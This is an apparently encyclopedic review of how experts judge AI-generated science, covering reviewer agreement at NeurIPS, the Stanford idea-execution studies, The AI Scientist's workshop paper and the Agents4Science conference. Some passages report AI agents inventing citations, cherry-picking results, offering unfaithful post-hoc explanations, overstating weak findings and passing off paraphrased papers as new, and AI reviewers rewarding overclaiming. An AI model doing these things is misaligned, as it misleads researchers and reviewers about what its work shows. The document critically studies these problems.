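# Human evaluation of AI-generated scientific results and the role of explanation

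## What reviewers judge and what an explanation gives them

In human evaluation of AI-generated scientific results, experts in the relevant field judge the quality of the ideas, papers, data analyses, candidate materials and proofs that AI systems produce. Most of the methods come from peer review, in which a journal or conference sends a manuscript to a few specialists before deciding whether to publish it.

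Adam, a robotic laboratory from the 2000s, formed hypotheses about yeast genes, tested them with its own equipment and revised them in light of the results. King (2026), whose group built Adam, counts it in *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* as the first machine to make new discoveries this way. Newer systems are AI agents, which are language models that run code, search and write over many steps with little human help. Some go from a research question to a finished manuscript. Machines in Adam's line logged their hypotheses and the origin of their data in machine-readable form, so anyone could audit a claim. A manuscript from a newer agent comes with no such assurance. Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026) point out in *Autonomous Research Agents* that it may rest on a weak baseline, a run that nobody can reproduce, an invented citation, or the best result picked afterwards from many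 attempts.

### Four questions about a result

Reviewers judge whether a result is correct, new, important, and suited to its intended purpose. A result can meet any one of these criteria and fail the rest.

Correctness is the easiest of these to judge. King holds that evaluators must settle it by testing against nature or by formal proof. For an experiment, they examine the quality of the measurements, the choice of analysis, independent replication, rival explanations, and whether the claim goes beyond the evidence. For a computation, someone else reruns the preserved code on the preserved data. For a proof, a proof assistant such as Lean can check every step by computer.

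Novelty is harder to judge, because a hypothesis that is new to the reviewer may already be in the literature. King asks for a search of papers, preprints, patents, databases and any other sources the model could access. Rediscovering a known law shows some competence, but the answer may have been in the training data. Combining known facts can still count as new if the system's contribution changed what people could predict, explain or do.

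A result can be true and new but still trivial. Reviewers usually have to guess how important a result is, because its importance tends to become clear only when other scientists do or don't build on it.

A result's purpose depends on the scientific goal, which may be a prediction, an explanation, a working method or substance, or a proof that others can build on. A protein, for example, is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape, and Google DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 predicts that shape from the chain's sequence. In CASP14, a contest in which assessors compare programs' predicted structures with experimental ones, its best predictions had a median backbone error of 0.96 ångströms (an ångström is a ten-billionth of a metre), against 2.8 for the runner-up. That is a superb result for a biologist who wants to know the shape.

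Balasco, Esposito and Vitagliano (2025), in *Structural Biology in the AlphaFold Era*, divide the folding problem into three parts: the forces that stabilise the folded state, the pathway by which the chain reaches it so quickly, and the prediction of the final structure. They judge AlphaFold close to success only on the third. They tested it on Gbeta1, a protein for which earlier experimenters had measured the effect of changing each amino acid. They gave AlphaFold versions with up to eight changes at once, any one of which could completely destabilise the real protein. It returned structures that looked like the original, wrongly suggesting that the mutated proteins would still fold.

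*The breakthrough in protein structure prediction* dismisses as semantics the objection that a solution has to bring understanding, and counts the basic task of predicting structure from sequence as solved for most proteins. It still acknowledges that AlphaFold 2 cannot predict the folding pathway, the protein's movements or its response to binding partners. The two articles therefore largely agree about what the program does but disagree about which goal should be called the "folding problem". Reviewers can have the same disagreement about almost any AI result if they don't define the goal beforehand.

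How much a reviewer needs to know about the model also depends on the goal. *Interpreting "Interpretability" and Explaining "Explainability" in Machine Learning in Physics* (Gambhir, Lucie-Smith and Thaler, 2026) discusses surrogates, which are fast learned stand-ins for slow simulations. A surrogate's inner workings can stay largely opaque as long as physicists know where it reproduces the simulation and where it fails. A reproducible workflow needs a structure that other people can follow and debug, whether or not the science is right. A claimed discovery needs a model that people can inspect and a link from what it learned to existing physics.

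### Three things that go by the name of explanation

An AI system's explanation of a result may provide any of three things, each of which helps a reviewer with a different part of the job.

**Traceability** means that a reader can follow each claim back to the data, code or source behind it. *ScientistOne* (2026) sets a standard for this, with separate chains of evidence for numbers, methods, conclusions and citations. A reported number must lead to a recorded output, such as an execution log, and a description of a method must lead to the code that implements it. A conclusion, such as that one method beats another by 5%, must follow from numerical or methodological claims by reasoning that a reader can verify.

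An explanation mostly saves the reviewer time. Rasheed and Banerjee (2026), in *From Fluent to Verifiable*, argue that most of the effort in checking an AI-written report goes into finding which passage supports which sentence, and that reading it takes little effort. Few systems help much with this. Ding and colleagues examined 24 runnable research systems and found that 83% release their code, but only 38% release the execution traces or the random seeds (the numbers that determine a program's random choices) needed to reproduce a run.

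A trace can also point to the wrong place. *Beyond fabrication* (2026) describes a program that takes the numbers in AI-written papers and searches for them in the files the agent left behind. One paper gave an entropy of 0.8749 bits, and the program found 0.87487 under a matching label in an output file. Another claim contained 0.1000, which occurred in 24 places in the files, but the best match was a configuration setting, and human annotators marked the claim as having the wrong source. Checking only that the number existed would not have caught this. Even a correct trace shows only that the paper reports its own run accurately, and the experiment may still be a bad one.

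**An account of why the model gave its output.** A model explanation shows which features or steps led a model to its answer. SHAP, a common technique, gives each input a share of the credit for a prediction. The standard for such explanations is faithfulness, meaning whether they match what the model computes. Faithfulness also matters for an agent's prose. King warns that a language model can produce a persuasive story after the fact that has little to do with how it reached its conclusion.

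Oh and Jin (2026), in *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models*, argue that an accurate model and a faithful explanation do not add up to knowledge of the world, even if both are perfect. Testing reliability means comparing the model's predictions with what happens, and testing faithfulness means comparing the explanation with the model. Neither test compares how the model reaches an answer with how nature produces the outcome. For example, a barometer predicts storms well, but a complete account of its needle and spring would not tell a reader why storms form.

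Oh and Jin agree that good tracking is all the justification a scientist needs for a prediction, but they deny that it is enough for a claim about mechanism. There, an explanation of the model can give a scientist a candidate hypothesis, and only once independent theory, evidence from better-known systems or a new experiment supports it. Explanations are still useful to reviewers, because one showing that a model relied on a quirk of its training data is a good reason to distrust the result.

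Scientists usually take an explanation to be **an account of why the result is true**. Its aim is understanding, which means that a person grasps why the result holds and shows it by applying that knowledge to new cases. In *On scientific understanding with artificial intelligence*, Krenn, Pollice and colleagues (2022) imagine an oracle that correctly predicts every experiment, and say that scientists would not be satisfied with it. They borrow a criterion from the philosophers Henk de Regt and Dennis Dieks. Scientists understand a phenomenon if they have an intelligible theory of it, and a theory is intelligible to them if they can recognise its characteristic consequences without doing the exact calculation. Discovering the best battery material yet would therefore bring no understanding if chemists could not use the principle behind it elsewhere, however well the battery worked.

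An advantage of this criterion is that experimenters can test for it. King takes up a stricter version from the computer scientist Donald Michie, who in 1988 distinguished three grades of machine learning. A weak learner improves its predictions from data. A strong learner also expresses what it has learned in explicit symbols. An ultra-strong learner conveys it in a form that makes people measurably better at the task than studying the data alone would. Muggleton and colleagues found a case of ultra-strong learning in a 2018 experiment that King reports. Participants could not reliably infer a relational concept from examples, but they applied it correctly to unseen cases once they had the definition a program had learned.

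### Measures, forms and judges

Answering the four questions directly takes a lot of work, so evaluators often use a proxy measure, an easily scored quantity that stands in for the value they care about, as citation counts do for influence. Ding and colleagues object that evaluations of research agents mostly record whether the agent completed its task, and that readers then infer from this that the science had value.

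A rubric is a list of conditions that a grader checks one by one, such as whether the code runs and whether the analysis handles a known source of bias. It makes different graders' marks easier to compare, but it can miss whatever its author failed to list. Conference reviewing is looser, and two reviewers can give the same rating for opposite reasons. In its 2021 review form, NeurIPS, one of the largest machine-learning conferences, asked reviewers to discuss originality, quality, clarity and significance in prose and then give one overall rating from 1 to 10.

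An AI reviewer is a language model that scores or criticises a paper instead of, or alongside, a human referee. King considers AI review insufficient for establishing correctness. In blinded review, the judge does not know who or what produced the work. This hides the authors' names and reputations for ordinary papers, and it can also hide that a machine wrote the AI-generated ones. Blinding can make tracing harder, because the logs a reviewer would need to check a claim may also reveal that an agent did the work.

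### How far human reviewers agree

Reviewers' verdicts on an AI result are easier to interpret if we know how often reviewers agree with each other. Inter-rater agreement is the rate at which independent reviewers of the same work reach the same verdict. The raw rate is misleading when one verdict is much more common than the other, because two reviewers who reject nearly everything will agree most of the time even if they don't read the work.

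Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose two reviewers each accept 25 of 100 papers and agree on 70, with both accepting 10 and both rejecting 60. If they had decided at random at those rates, both would accept a paper with probability 0.25 × 0.25 = 0.0625 and both would reject it with probability 0.75 × 0.75 = 0.5625, so chance alone would give 62.5% agreement. Kappa is then (0.70 − 0.625) / (1 − 0.625) = 0.20, which means their agreement is only a fifth of the way from chance (0) to perfect agreement (1).

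NeurIPS has twice had two committees review the same submissions separately. In 2014 the programme chairs, Corinna Cortes and Neil Lawrence, did this with about a tenth of the submissions, picked at random. They describe the experiment in *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (2021). The 2021 chairs repeated it on a larger scale, as *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2023) reports. They assigned each chosen paper two area chairs (who oversee its reviewers and recommend a decision) and twice the usual number of reviewers, then split these at random between two copies of the paper. The committees did not know that a second copy existed.

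| | 2014 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Papers compared | 166 | 882 |
| Split accept/reject decisions | 43 (25.9%) | 203 (23.0%) |
| Split decisions expected by chance | 37.5% | 35.1% |
| Acceptances that the other committee contradicted | 49% | 51% |
| Cohen's kappa, from the published counts | 0.33 | 0.34 |

So in both years, a rerun of the process would have replaced about half of the accepted papers. The 2021 figures, if anything, slightly overstate agreement, because the 882 papers include 118 that their authors withdrew after seeing the first reviews, and these count as agreement. Without them, the share of split decisions rises to 26.6% and kappa falls to about 0.31.

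Some of this disagreement is harmless. When Beygelzimer and colleagues asked area chairs and senior area chairs about the split papers, 48% of the responses described the paper as borderline, with no real disagreement. But on 24 papers, the two committees were each unanimous and reached opposite verdicts. In some of these cases, one committee had found a serious fault, such as an incorrect proof, that the other had missed, which differences in taste cannot explain. Agreement was also lowest on the top-rated papers. One set of committees selected 29 papers for talks and the other selected 25, with 3 in common.

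To find the source of the noise, Cortes and Lawrence modelled each 2014 score as the sum of a quality that all reviewers of the paper perceive, a reviewer's general harshness or leniency, and that reviewer's particular opinion of the paper. Once they removed harshness, shared quality and private opinion contributed almost equally to the variation in scores (variances of 1.28 and 1.27). They also warn against treating consistency as the goal, because two committees that accepted papers for the length of their reference lists would agree with each other and still be wrong. Seven years later, the scores of accepted papers had no significant correlation with citations (0.051, with a standard error of 0.049), while rejected papers with higher scores did tend to have more citations. Citations are only a proxy for quality, but the pattern is consistent with reviewers being able to recognise weak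 papers but not rank good ones.

These are verdicts of whole committees, usually with three or more reviewers, on machine-learning papers, and other fields may do better or worse. They still provide a baseline for comparison. A single acceptance is weak evidence of an AI-written paper's quality, and an automated judge that disagrees with a human panel on a quarter of papers may do no worse than a second human panel would.

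### King's dimensions of evaluation

King lists fourteen qualities that evaluators of an AI system for science should report separately, including calibration (whether the system's stated confidence matches how often it is right), cost and the amount of human intervention. He opposes a single score because it would hide trade-offs, such as when a system is highly autonomous but produces weak science. He lists nine groups of requirements for the Nobel Turing Challenge, which aims to build AI systems by 2050 that can make Nobel-quality discoveries.

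| Dimension | What the evaluator asks | Strong evidence, according to King |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness | Is the claim true or well supported? | Independent experiment, observation or proof |
| Novelty | Did anyone already know the main idea? | Thorough prior-art search, plus a record made in advance |
| Autonomy | Which scientific decisions did the system make? | Full log of human interventions and of where things came from |
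| Generality | Does the ability carry over? | Results in new fields, tasks and instruments |
| Efficiency | How much reliable knowledge per unit of resources? | Comparison of the whole process with humans and other algorithms |
| Reproducibility | Does the conclusion hold when others implement it? | Replication at other sites with other methods |
| Explanation | Do people understand more than before? | Controlled study of human performance |
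| Safety | Did the system stay within justified limits? | Adversarial tests, audits, incident records |
| Significance | How important is the result? | Independent experts, and what later science makes of it |

Autonomy, generality, efficiency and safety describe the system, and a referee with only one manuscript can rarely judge them. The other five criteria concern the result itself. King counts only the third of the senses above as "explanation", and sets a demanding standard for it, a measured improvement in what people can do. Traces are relevant to novelty and autonomy, because a record of who supplied which idea keeps a human's insight from being credited to the machine.

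The table has no row for purpose, so an evaluator has to state the scientific goal before filling it in. Otherwise, one reader will score AlphaFold's structures well on correctness and another will score them badly. Significance is the only row in which King's strong evidence relies on expert opinion, and it is also where the NeurIPS committees had the most trouble agreeing. King combines that opinion with evidence from later research, which is not available to a reviewer who has to decide soon.

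## Research ideas rated before and after they were carried out

A research proposal is the earliest piece of an AI system's work that a reviewer can judge. It has no results to check, so the reviewer has to guess whether the method will work. Two linked experiments from Stanford University tested how accurate these guesses are. In the first, researchers wrote blinded reviews of proposals by people and by a language model. In the second, other researchers spent about a hundred hours each carrying out some of the same proposals, and new reviewers scored the finished work.

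### Scoring the proposals

In *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?*, Si, Yang and Hashimoto (2024) recruited 49 researchers in natural language processing (NLP), the field that builds and studies language models, to write one proposal each. All the proposals were about prompting, which means getting better answers from a language model by changing its instructions rather than the model itself. Such projects need little computing hardware, which made the second experiment affordable.

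The team fixed seven topics because people and models choosing freely might have picked different ones, and the scores would then have reflected the reviewers' preferences among topics. The topics were bias, coding, safety, multilinguality, factuality, mathematics and uncertainty. Each writer chose one, and an AI agent produced a proposal on the same topic.

Writing style could also give the source away. All the proposals followed the same template, with fields for the problem, motivation, method, experiment plan, test cases and a fallback plan. A language model then rewrote every proposal in one style, and Si checked by hand that the human proposals had kept their content. In a small test, experts could tell the rewritten human and AI proposals apart only 50% of the time, which is no better than chance. The AI proposals were still longer, averaging 1,186 words compared with 902 for the human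 ones, and the extra detail may have helped the AI proposals a little.

The agent ran on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in June 2024. It searched for related papers and wrote 4,000 candidate ideas per topic, of which only about 200 remained after the team removed near-duplicates. The model ranked these by comparing them in pairs over five rounds, giving an idea one point for each win. The team had tested this ranker on pairs of old submissions to ICLR, a large machine-learning conference. Given one accepted and one rejected paper, it picked the accepted one 71.4% of the time. The top-ranked ideas went to the reviewers. Si also chose a second set of 49 ideas from the agent's output by hand, and only 17 of these were in the agent's own selection.

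The human ideas were not filtered this way. The experts who wrote them spent 5.5 hours on average, 37 of the 49 thought of the idea on the spot, and they placed it on average in the top 43% of their past ideas. The study therefore compared an agent's few best ideas out of hundreds with fairly typical ideas from experts.

Seventy-nine reviewers wrote 298 reviews, with scores from 1 to 10. The table gives the average per proposal, and an asterisk marks a significant difference from the human ideas (p < 0.05, after correcting for multiple comparisons).

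| Score | Human ideas | AI ideas, agent's selection | AI ideas, Si's selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.86 | 5.62* | 5.78* |
| Excitement | 4.56 | 5.18 | 5.45* |
| Feasibility | 6.53 | 6.30 | 6.41 |
| Expected effectiveness | 5.10 | 5.48 | 5.57 |
| Overall | 4.69 | 4.83 | 5.32 |

The team compared the scores in three ways. The first test counted each review separately, which gives the most data but treats several reviews of one proposal as independent evidence. The second avoided this by averaging the scores for each proposal, as in the table. The third subtracted each reviewer's average score for human ideas from their average for AI ideas, so that a lenient reviewer could not skew the result. The AI ideas scored significantly higher on novelty in all three tests. The ideas the agent itself selected also scored significantly higher on excitement in two of them. The AI ideas scored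 slightly lower on feasibility in every test, but the difference was never significant.

Reviewers' overall scores correlated strongly with excitement (0.85) and novelty (0.73) but hardly at all with feasibility (0.10), so they apparently gave little weight to whether a project could be done. They agreed with each other about which proposals were strong and which were weak only 56.1% of the time, compared with 50% by chance and 66% for NeurIPS 2021 reviewers on the same measure.

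### Carrying the ideas out

Si, Hashimoto and Yang then recruited researchers to turn the proposals into projects for *The Ideation-Execution Gap* (2025), which appeared at ICLR 2026. Each participant named preferred topics and received a random proposal on one of them, without learning whether a person or a model had written it. Sixty-six people started and 43 finished, 19 with human ideas and 24 with AI ideas. Only one dropout blamed the idea, saying it was too vague to carry out.

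The participants had three months and received $20 an hour plus a $600 bonus. They worked for 103 hours on average (112.6 for human ideas and 93.7 for AI ideas), and each submitted code and a paper of at least four pages. They could change details of the experiments, such as the dataset, but not the proposed method. Both groups made about three changes per project. Fifty-eight reviewers then wrote 181 blinded reviews, four or five per project, based on both the paper and the code.

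| Score | Human ideas: before → after | Change | AI ideas: before → after | Change | p-value for the difference in change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.91 → 4.90 | −0.01 | 5.78 → 4.73 | −1.05 | 0.025 |
| Excitement | 4.40 → 4.48 | +0.08 | 5.65 → 3.90 | −1.76 | 0.001 |
| Effectiveness | 4.83 → 4.78 | −0.05 | 6.00 → 4.13 | −1.88 | 0.003 |
| Overall | 4.60 → 3.97 | −0.63 | 5.38 → 3.41 | −1.98 | 0.004 |

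Before execution, the AI ideas scored significantly higher than the human ideas on all four measures. Afterwards they scored lower on all four, but none of these differences was significant when each project was counted once (p-values from 0.18 to 0.59). When the team counted every review separately, the human projects scored significantly higher on excitement, effectiveness, soundness and the overall score, though that test again treats several reviews of one project as independent. Si and colleagues say they lack the statistical power to confirm their preregistered hypothesis that the finished projects would differ in quality. The study is therefore good evidence that the AI ideas' scores fell more than the human ideas' scores, but only weak evidence that the AI projects ended up worse.

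Stricter reviewers in the second round can't explain the result, because they would have marked down the human projects as well. Careless execution of the AI ideas is a more serious worry, because people spent 19 fewer hours on them. But reviewers found practically no difference in how faithfully the projects followed their proposals (6.48 out of 10 for human ideas, 6.42 for AI ideas) or in code quality (3.58 out of 5 for both).

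Chance in the selection of ideas accounts for part of the gap. The AI ideas that people carried out started with an average effectiveness score of 6.00, compared with about 5.5 for AI ideas in the first study. The human ideas they carried out started at 4.83, compared with 5.10 in the first study. Scores that are high or low partly by chance tend to move back towards the average when ideas are rated again. Measured from the first study's averages, effectiveness falls by about 0.3 points for human ideas and 1.4 for AI ideas, a difference of about 1.1 points rather than the published 1.8. This adjustment barely changes the result for novelty.

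### What reviewers noticed only afterwards

Si and colleagues sorted the written comments from both rounds into ten categories. Reviewers of the proposals rarely discussed experimental design and almost entirely overlooked missing baselines (existing methods that a new one has to beat), high running costs and poor generalisation to other settings. Reviewers of the finished projects raised all of these issues, and nearly all of these reviewers also considered the measured performance.

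Some of the flaws were in the ideas themselves. One AI idea, "Empathetic Cascading Networks", did not do much better than a basic prompt for empathy, and a reviewer said "Adaptive Contextual Pruning" needed a lot of computation. Other complaints were about the experiments. One project used different metrics from earlier work, and another compared its method only with the simplest baselines. A different researcher working from the same proposal might have avoided these problems with the experiments, so the scores after execution don't measure the idea alone either.

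The AI proposal "Sociolinguistic Role-Play Prompting" called for native speakers and cultural experts to rate the model's answers, and one reviewer thought this could be a major contribution. Human raters are expensive and slow, so the researcher who carried out the proposal used a language model instead, and a reviewer of the finished paper criticised the lack of human evaluation. Researchers made this change to six AI ideas and no human ones. Even when the team excluded those six, ratings fell significantly more for AI ideas than for human ones.

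Many reviewers of proposals had made their praise conditional on success. One wrote of an AI idea for reducing bias, "Assuming the experiments are successful and thorough, it would be a solid paper," and added that the method might just as well fail and teach nobody anything. A score given on that assumption mostly measures how valuable the project would be if it worked, while a score given after the project is carried out also depends on whether it worked. Authors can raise a proposal's score by promising more, and an agent that generates thousands of ideas and keeps those that look most like accepted papers may end up doing the same.

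A proposal's motivation section contains an explanation of why the method should work, but no data or code supports it yet, so reviewers can judge only whether it sounds plausible. In the second study, scores given before execution correlated weakly in most cases with scores given after it. For excitement about AI ideas, the correlation was moderately negative.

### Predicting which ideas will work

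In one study, experts who were asked directly which research ideas would succeed did no better than chance. Wen, Si and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, gave NLP researchers pairs of methods from published papers, with the results removed, and asked which had performed better on a set of benchmarks. Five specialists judged each of 45 pairs, spending about nine minutes per pair. Their majority vote was right for 48.9% of the pairs. Each expert agreed with the majority 75% of the time, compared with the 69% expected if all five had guessed at random. The experts also tended to choose the more mathematical method in pairs where it was the worse one.

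Wen and colleagues also trained a version of OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on 6,000 earlier pairs and let it search for related papers. It was right on 29 of the same 45 pairs (64.4%), seven more than the experts, and on 77% of a full test set of 1,585. Without this training, GPT-4.1 scored close to 50%, under a rule that marked an answer wrong if it changed when the two ideas swapped places.

The team then tested the trained system on projects from Si and colleagues' execution study, having it predict whether each new idea or its baseline would do better. It got 21 of 33 right (63.6%). Random guessing would do at least that well about 8% of the time, so the result is encouraging but weak evidence. The system also predicts only which method does better on benchmarks. There doesn't seem to be a study of whether AI raters can predict the scores that human reviewers give after execution.

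Most existing studies of AI raters compare them with people who have read only the proposal. In the 2024 study, the best of five AI raters separated the top quarter of ideas from the bottom quarter with 53.3% accuracy. For *Ideation Arena*, Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026) had 105 computer scientists make over 6,000 blinded comparisons between proposals from different AI systems, then tested 14 language models as judges. The best judge matched the experts' preference on overall quality 72.56% of the time, and the judges were weakest on feasibility. Even a perfect score on this test would only mean that the judge's output matches the experts' first impressions, which the execution study put in doubt.

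*HindSight* (2026) evaluates generated ideas by whether they match papers that researchers later published. Among 200 AI ideas, those that an AI judge rated as more novel were less likely to have a match (a correlation of −0.29). This is an imperfect test of novelty, since an original idea may have no match because nobody else thought of it. But the result suggests that an AI judge's novelty score is a poor guide to what researchers will go on to publish.

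*rTaste* (2026) comes closer to testing ideas by their outcomes. Six frontier models each read a recent NLP paper, proposed small follow-up experiments, and forecast whether each result would pass a threshold the model had set. A separate AI agent then attempted every experiment. Models that had done their own reading and searching did not forecast measurably better than the same models given only the original paper and the written plans. The study had no human forecasters for comparison, ran each condition once, and relied on models for all the labels.

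### Looking for the source of an idea

Novelty differs from the other three scores in the execution study because carrying out an idea can't make it less new. The novelty score of the AI ideas still fell by a full point, while that of the human ideas stayed the same. The second set of reviewers spent longer on each review (52 minutes on average, against 32) and had a finished paper to read, so they may have recognised more of the content from existing work.

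In *All That Glitters is Not Novel*, Gupta and Pruthi (2025) asked 13 experts to search for earlier work resembling each of 50 AI-generated research documents. The experts judged that 24% of the documents either paraphrased an existing paper, with a method that matched the original step by step, or borrowed substantially from one. The researchers who wrote the original papers confirmed these cases. The study won an Outstanding Paper award at ACL 2025, a leading NLP conference.

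A reviewer who only has to score novelty has little reason to search like this, because the quickest way to judge how new an idea seems is from memory. A paraphrase with a new name and new terminology can easily pass as new, especially if the original is a little outside the reviewer's specialty. Of the 298 reviews in the 2024 study, 80 linked to an existing paper as grounds for doubting an idea's novelty, so some reviewers clearly did search, but the others were not required to. Chen and colleagues told their judges to rate novelty without consulting outside papers. The borrowed documents lacked traceability because they did not credit their sources, so the reviewer had to find those sources.

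AI research agents often include an automatic novelty check that searches a database of papers and uses a language model to judge whether any are too similar to the proposed idea. Gupta and Pruthi tested such a check and the commercial plagiarism detector Turnitin on proposals that they had deliberately plagiarised, and found both inadequate. *Do AI Scientists Know What's New?* (2026) reports that the checks that reject the most unoriginal work also reject the most ideas that human researchers later carried out.

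The 24% figure does not show that AI systems borrow more than people do. Pruthi acknowledges in his slides on the study that the experts looked only at AI-generated documents, and that for human papers the team had to rely on signs of plagiarism in existing peer reviews. Experts told to look for overlap may also count similarities they would otherwise ignore. A fair comparison would give the experts AI and human proposals mixed together and unlabelled.

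### Newer models and other fields

The execution study used 43 projects, all about prompting, and one agent built on a 2024 model. Si and colleagues note that the results might differ for ideas that need large-scale training or data collection, and for ideas outside AI research. Nobody appears to have repeated the study with 2026 models.

Newer studies at the proposal stage give mixed results. In a blinded comparison in *AInstein* (2025), experts again found language models' solutions to research problems from ICLR 2026 more novel than the published solutions, with no significant difference in feasibility, but the sample was only 20. Results also depend on the agent built around a model. In Chen and colleagues' ranking, DeepSeek V3.2 came seventh on its own and second inside the agent AI-Researcher, while every other agent built on it did worse than the model alone. The size of the drop that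 Si and colleagues measured may therefore not apply even to other agents of the same period.

The closest thing to an update is a blinded review in *IdeaTaste* (Zhong, Xu and colleagues, 2026), in which eleven reviewers assessed 96 AI proposals and 96 papers from 2026 in four areas of AI research. The proposals came from six models, four of them released in 2026, though most were small or fast models. On a scale from 0 to 100, the AI proposals averaged 39 overall and the papers 49. The proposals trailed by only 4 points on presentation, but by 12 on feasibility and 20 on expected success.

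The new study made a different comparison from the one in 2024, when reviewers expected the AI ideas to work slightly better than the human ones, so its result is not a clear reversal. The human ideas in the new study came from completed papers, and researchers tend to drop failing ideas before that point, whereas most of the human ideas in 2024 were a few days old. The blinding was also much weaker in the new study, where reviewers labelled 86% of the AI proposals and 39% of the human papers as AI-generated. Reviewers who recognise a proposal as AI-generated, and have heard that such ideas tend to disappoint, may mark it down for that reason.

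Zhong and colleagues also compared the content of more than 90,000 AI proposals with what researchers published in 2026. The proposals matched human papers far more often on the problem and the motivation than on the approach or the research plan. Human papers also match each other less on approaches, but DeepSeek-V4-Flash, one of the 2026 models, still fell further short on approaches after allowing for this. In the blinded review, that model's 16 proposals scored higher than the human papers on soundness, presentation and contribution, but lower on feasibility and expected success.

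## AI-written papers sent to human peer review

In the Stanford execution study, people carried out the AI-generated ideas, so reviewers had good reason to believe the experiments had taken place. Reviewers lose that assurance when an AI agent does the whole project. The paper still has tables, figures and an account of why the method works, but reviewers can usually judge these only from the text.

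### A workshop paper by The AI Scientist

The Tokyo company Sakana AI and researchers at Oxford and the University of British Columbia developed The AI Scientist, a system for machine-learning research. Lu, Lu and colleagues (2026) describe it in *Towards end-to-end automation of AI research*, published in Nature. Sakana AI gave the first version a simple working program to modify. The later version, which wrote the papers sent to peer review, writes its own code.

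The system first proposes research directions, searches the literature, and discards ideas too close to existing work. It then writes several versions of an experiment, runs them, sets aside those that crash, and builds further versions on the most promising one. This search has four stages: a basic working program, tuning, the main experiments, and ablation studies, which remove or change one component at a time to see what it contributes. The system then writes the paper from its notes and plots, and an automated reviewer scores it. The whole process takes from a few hours to more than 15.

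For a test with human reviewers, the team chose I Can't Believe It's Not Better, an ICLR 2025 workshop on deep learning ideas that did not work as hoped. Workshops are smaller meetings attached to a conference, and getting a paper into one is easier than into the main conference. The ICLR leadership, the workshop's organisers and a university ethics board agreed to the experiment.

The team gave the system the workshop's theme and picked the most promising outputs at each stage, which left three manuscripts. They selected for ideas that suited the workshop, code that implemented the idea correctly and ran without errors, and correct formatting. Nobody edited the ideas, code or text.

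The workshop reviewed 43 papers, including these three. Reviewers knew that some submissions were AI-generated but not which ones, and they could opt out of reviewing any that might be. One of the three papers received scores of 6, 7 and 6 (weak accept, accept, weak accept), which put it in the top 45% of submissions. The organisers said they would very likely have accepted it. The other two fell below the acceptance threshold. The team withdrew all three, as it had decided in advance, because it did not want to set a precedent before the field had standards for disclosing and evaluating such work.

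### What the acceptance is worth

The workshop accepted 70% of submissions, compared with 32% at the main ICLR conference. If three papers each had an independent 70% chance of acceptance, about two would be accepted on average, and at least one would be accepted 97% of the time. One acceptance out of three is therefore no better than the expected result for three ordinary workshop submissions. Lu and colleagues also reviewed the papers themselves and concluded that one met the workshop's standard and none met the main conference's.

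They argue that picking the best outputs by hand only saved money, because the system would have written the same papers anyway, along with others. That is a fair defence of the claim that a machine can produce such a paper, but it doesn't show how often the system does so, which a reader who receives an unselected paper needs to know.

During selection, the team also checked that the code implemented the idea, which a reviewer with only a manuscript cannot do. This check is particularly important for a negative result. A method may fail to improve anything because the idea is wrong or because the program has a bug, and the table of results can look the same in both cases.

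The accepted paper found that a technique did not improve how neural networks learn. *AI scientists are changing research institutions* (The Point, 2026), apparently a reprint of Nature's own editorial, calls this finding underwhelming and says the editors were interested in how the work was done. The workshop was meant for discussing instructive failures, and three reviewers thought the paper was good enough for that. Their scores are not evidence that the result replicates or that other researchers will use it.

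### How the team validated its automated reviewer

Human review is too slow for comparing hundreds of generated papers, so Lu and colleagues built an AI reviewer on OpenAI's o4-mini. It writes five separate reviews of a paper under the NeurIPS guidelines, then acts as area chair to combine them into a decision. The team tested it on ICLR papers with known decisions, using one set of 1,000 from 2017–2024 and another set from 2025, after the model's training data ended. The human baseline came from the NeurIPS 2021 experiment with two committees.

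| | Human committees, NeurIPS 2021 | AI reviewer, ICLR 2017–2024 | AI reviewer, ICLR 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced accuracy | 0.66 | 0.69 | 0.66 |
| Rejected papers that it accepted | 17% | 45% | 52% |
| Accepted papers that it rejected | 52% | 17% | 17% |
| F1 score | 0.49 | 0.62 | 0.67 |

Balanced accuracy is the average of a judge's accuracy on accepted papers and its accuracy on rejected ones. The AI reviewer matches people on this measure but makes the opposite mistakes. It turns down few of the accepted papers and lets in about half of the rejected ones.

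The AI reviewer seems clearly better on F1 score, which measures how well a judge picks out the accepted papers, but F1 also depends on the share of papers accepted. The conference had accepted 44% of the 2025 set, so a judge that accepted everything would score about 0.61. Lu and colleagues acknowledge that the ICLR and NeurIPS papers are different pools and that the comparison is inexact.

They then used the AI reviewer to show that The AI Scientist's papers improve with newer models and more computing power. This use of the reviewer is less reliable, because they had validated it on papers submitted to a conference for human authors. Ding and colleagues cite audits in which AI reviewers inflated the scores of AI-written papers and rewarded confident overclaiming. Some of the improvement may therefore be that the papers sound more convincing.

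### A conference with AI authors and AI reviewers

Agents4Science, an online conference in October 2025, required every paper to have an AI system as its main author but allowed human co-authors. *Exploring the use of AI authors and reviewers at Agents4Science* (Bianchi, Queen and colleagues, 2025) is the organisers' report on the event. They received 315 submissions and rejected 62 as incomplete. Three AI reviewers, built on GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4, scored the other 253 from 1 to 6. A human expert, who did not see the AI reviews, then reviewed each of the 79 papers with an average score of at least 4. The organisers considered both kinds of review and accepted 48 papers.

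The AI reviewers applied very different standards, with average scores of 2.30 from GPT-5, 3.0 from Claude and 4.23 from Gemini. On the 79 papers with a human review, GPT-5's score differed from the expert's by 0.91 points on average, Claude's by 1.09 and Gemini's by 2.73, on a scale where the largest possible gap is 5. Gemini described one paper as groundbreaking and "technically flawless", but the human reviewer of that paper suspected that the experiments were unfinished or that the paper included only the favourable results.

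The AI reviewers found real errors. One noticed that a statistic in the text of a paper differed from the same statistic in its table, and all three spotted a mismatch between another paper's abstract and its contents. But experts saw only papers that the AI panel had rated highly, so the conference provides no evidence about how many of the other 174 papers an expert would have liked.

Human reviewers mainly found the papers lacking in creativity. Bianchi and colleagues say some of the papers seemed technically correct but uninspired. Several human co-authors had the same complaint about the models they worked with, and said that the ideas lacked deep knowledge of the field or that the models overstated weak findings. There were exceptions, such as an economics professor who called a paper on simulated job markets really interesting and its results well supported.

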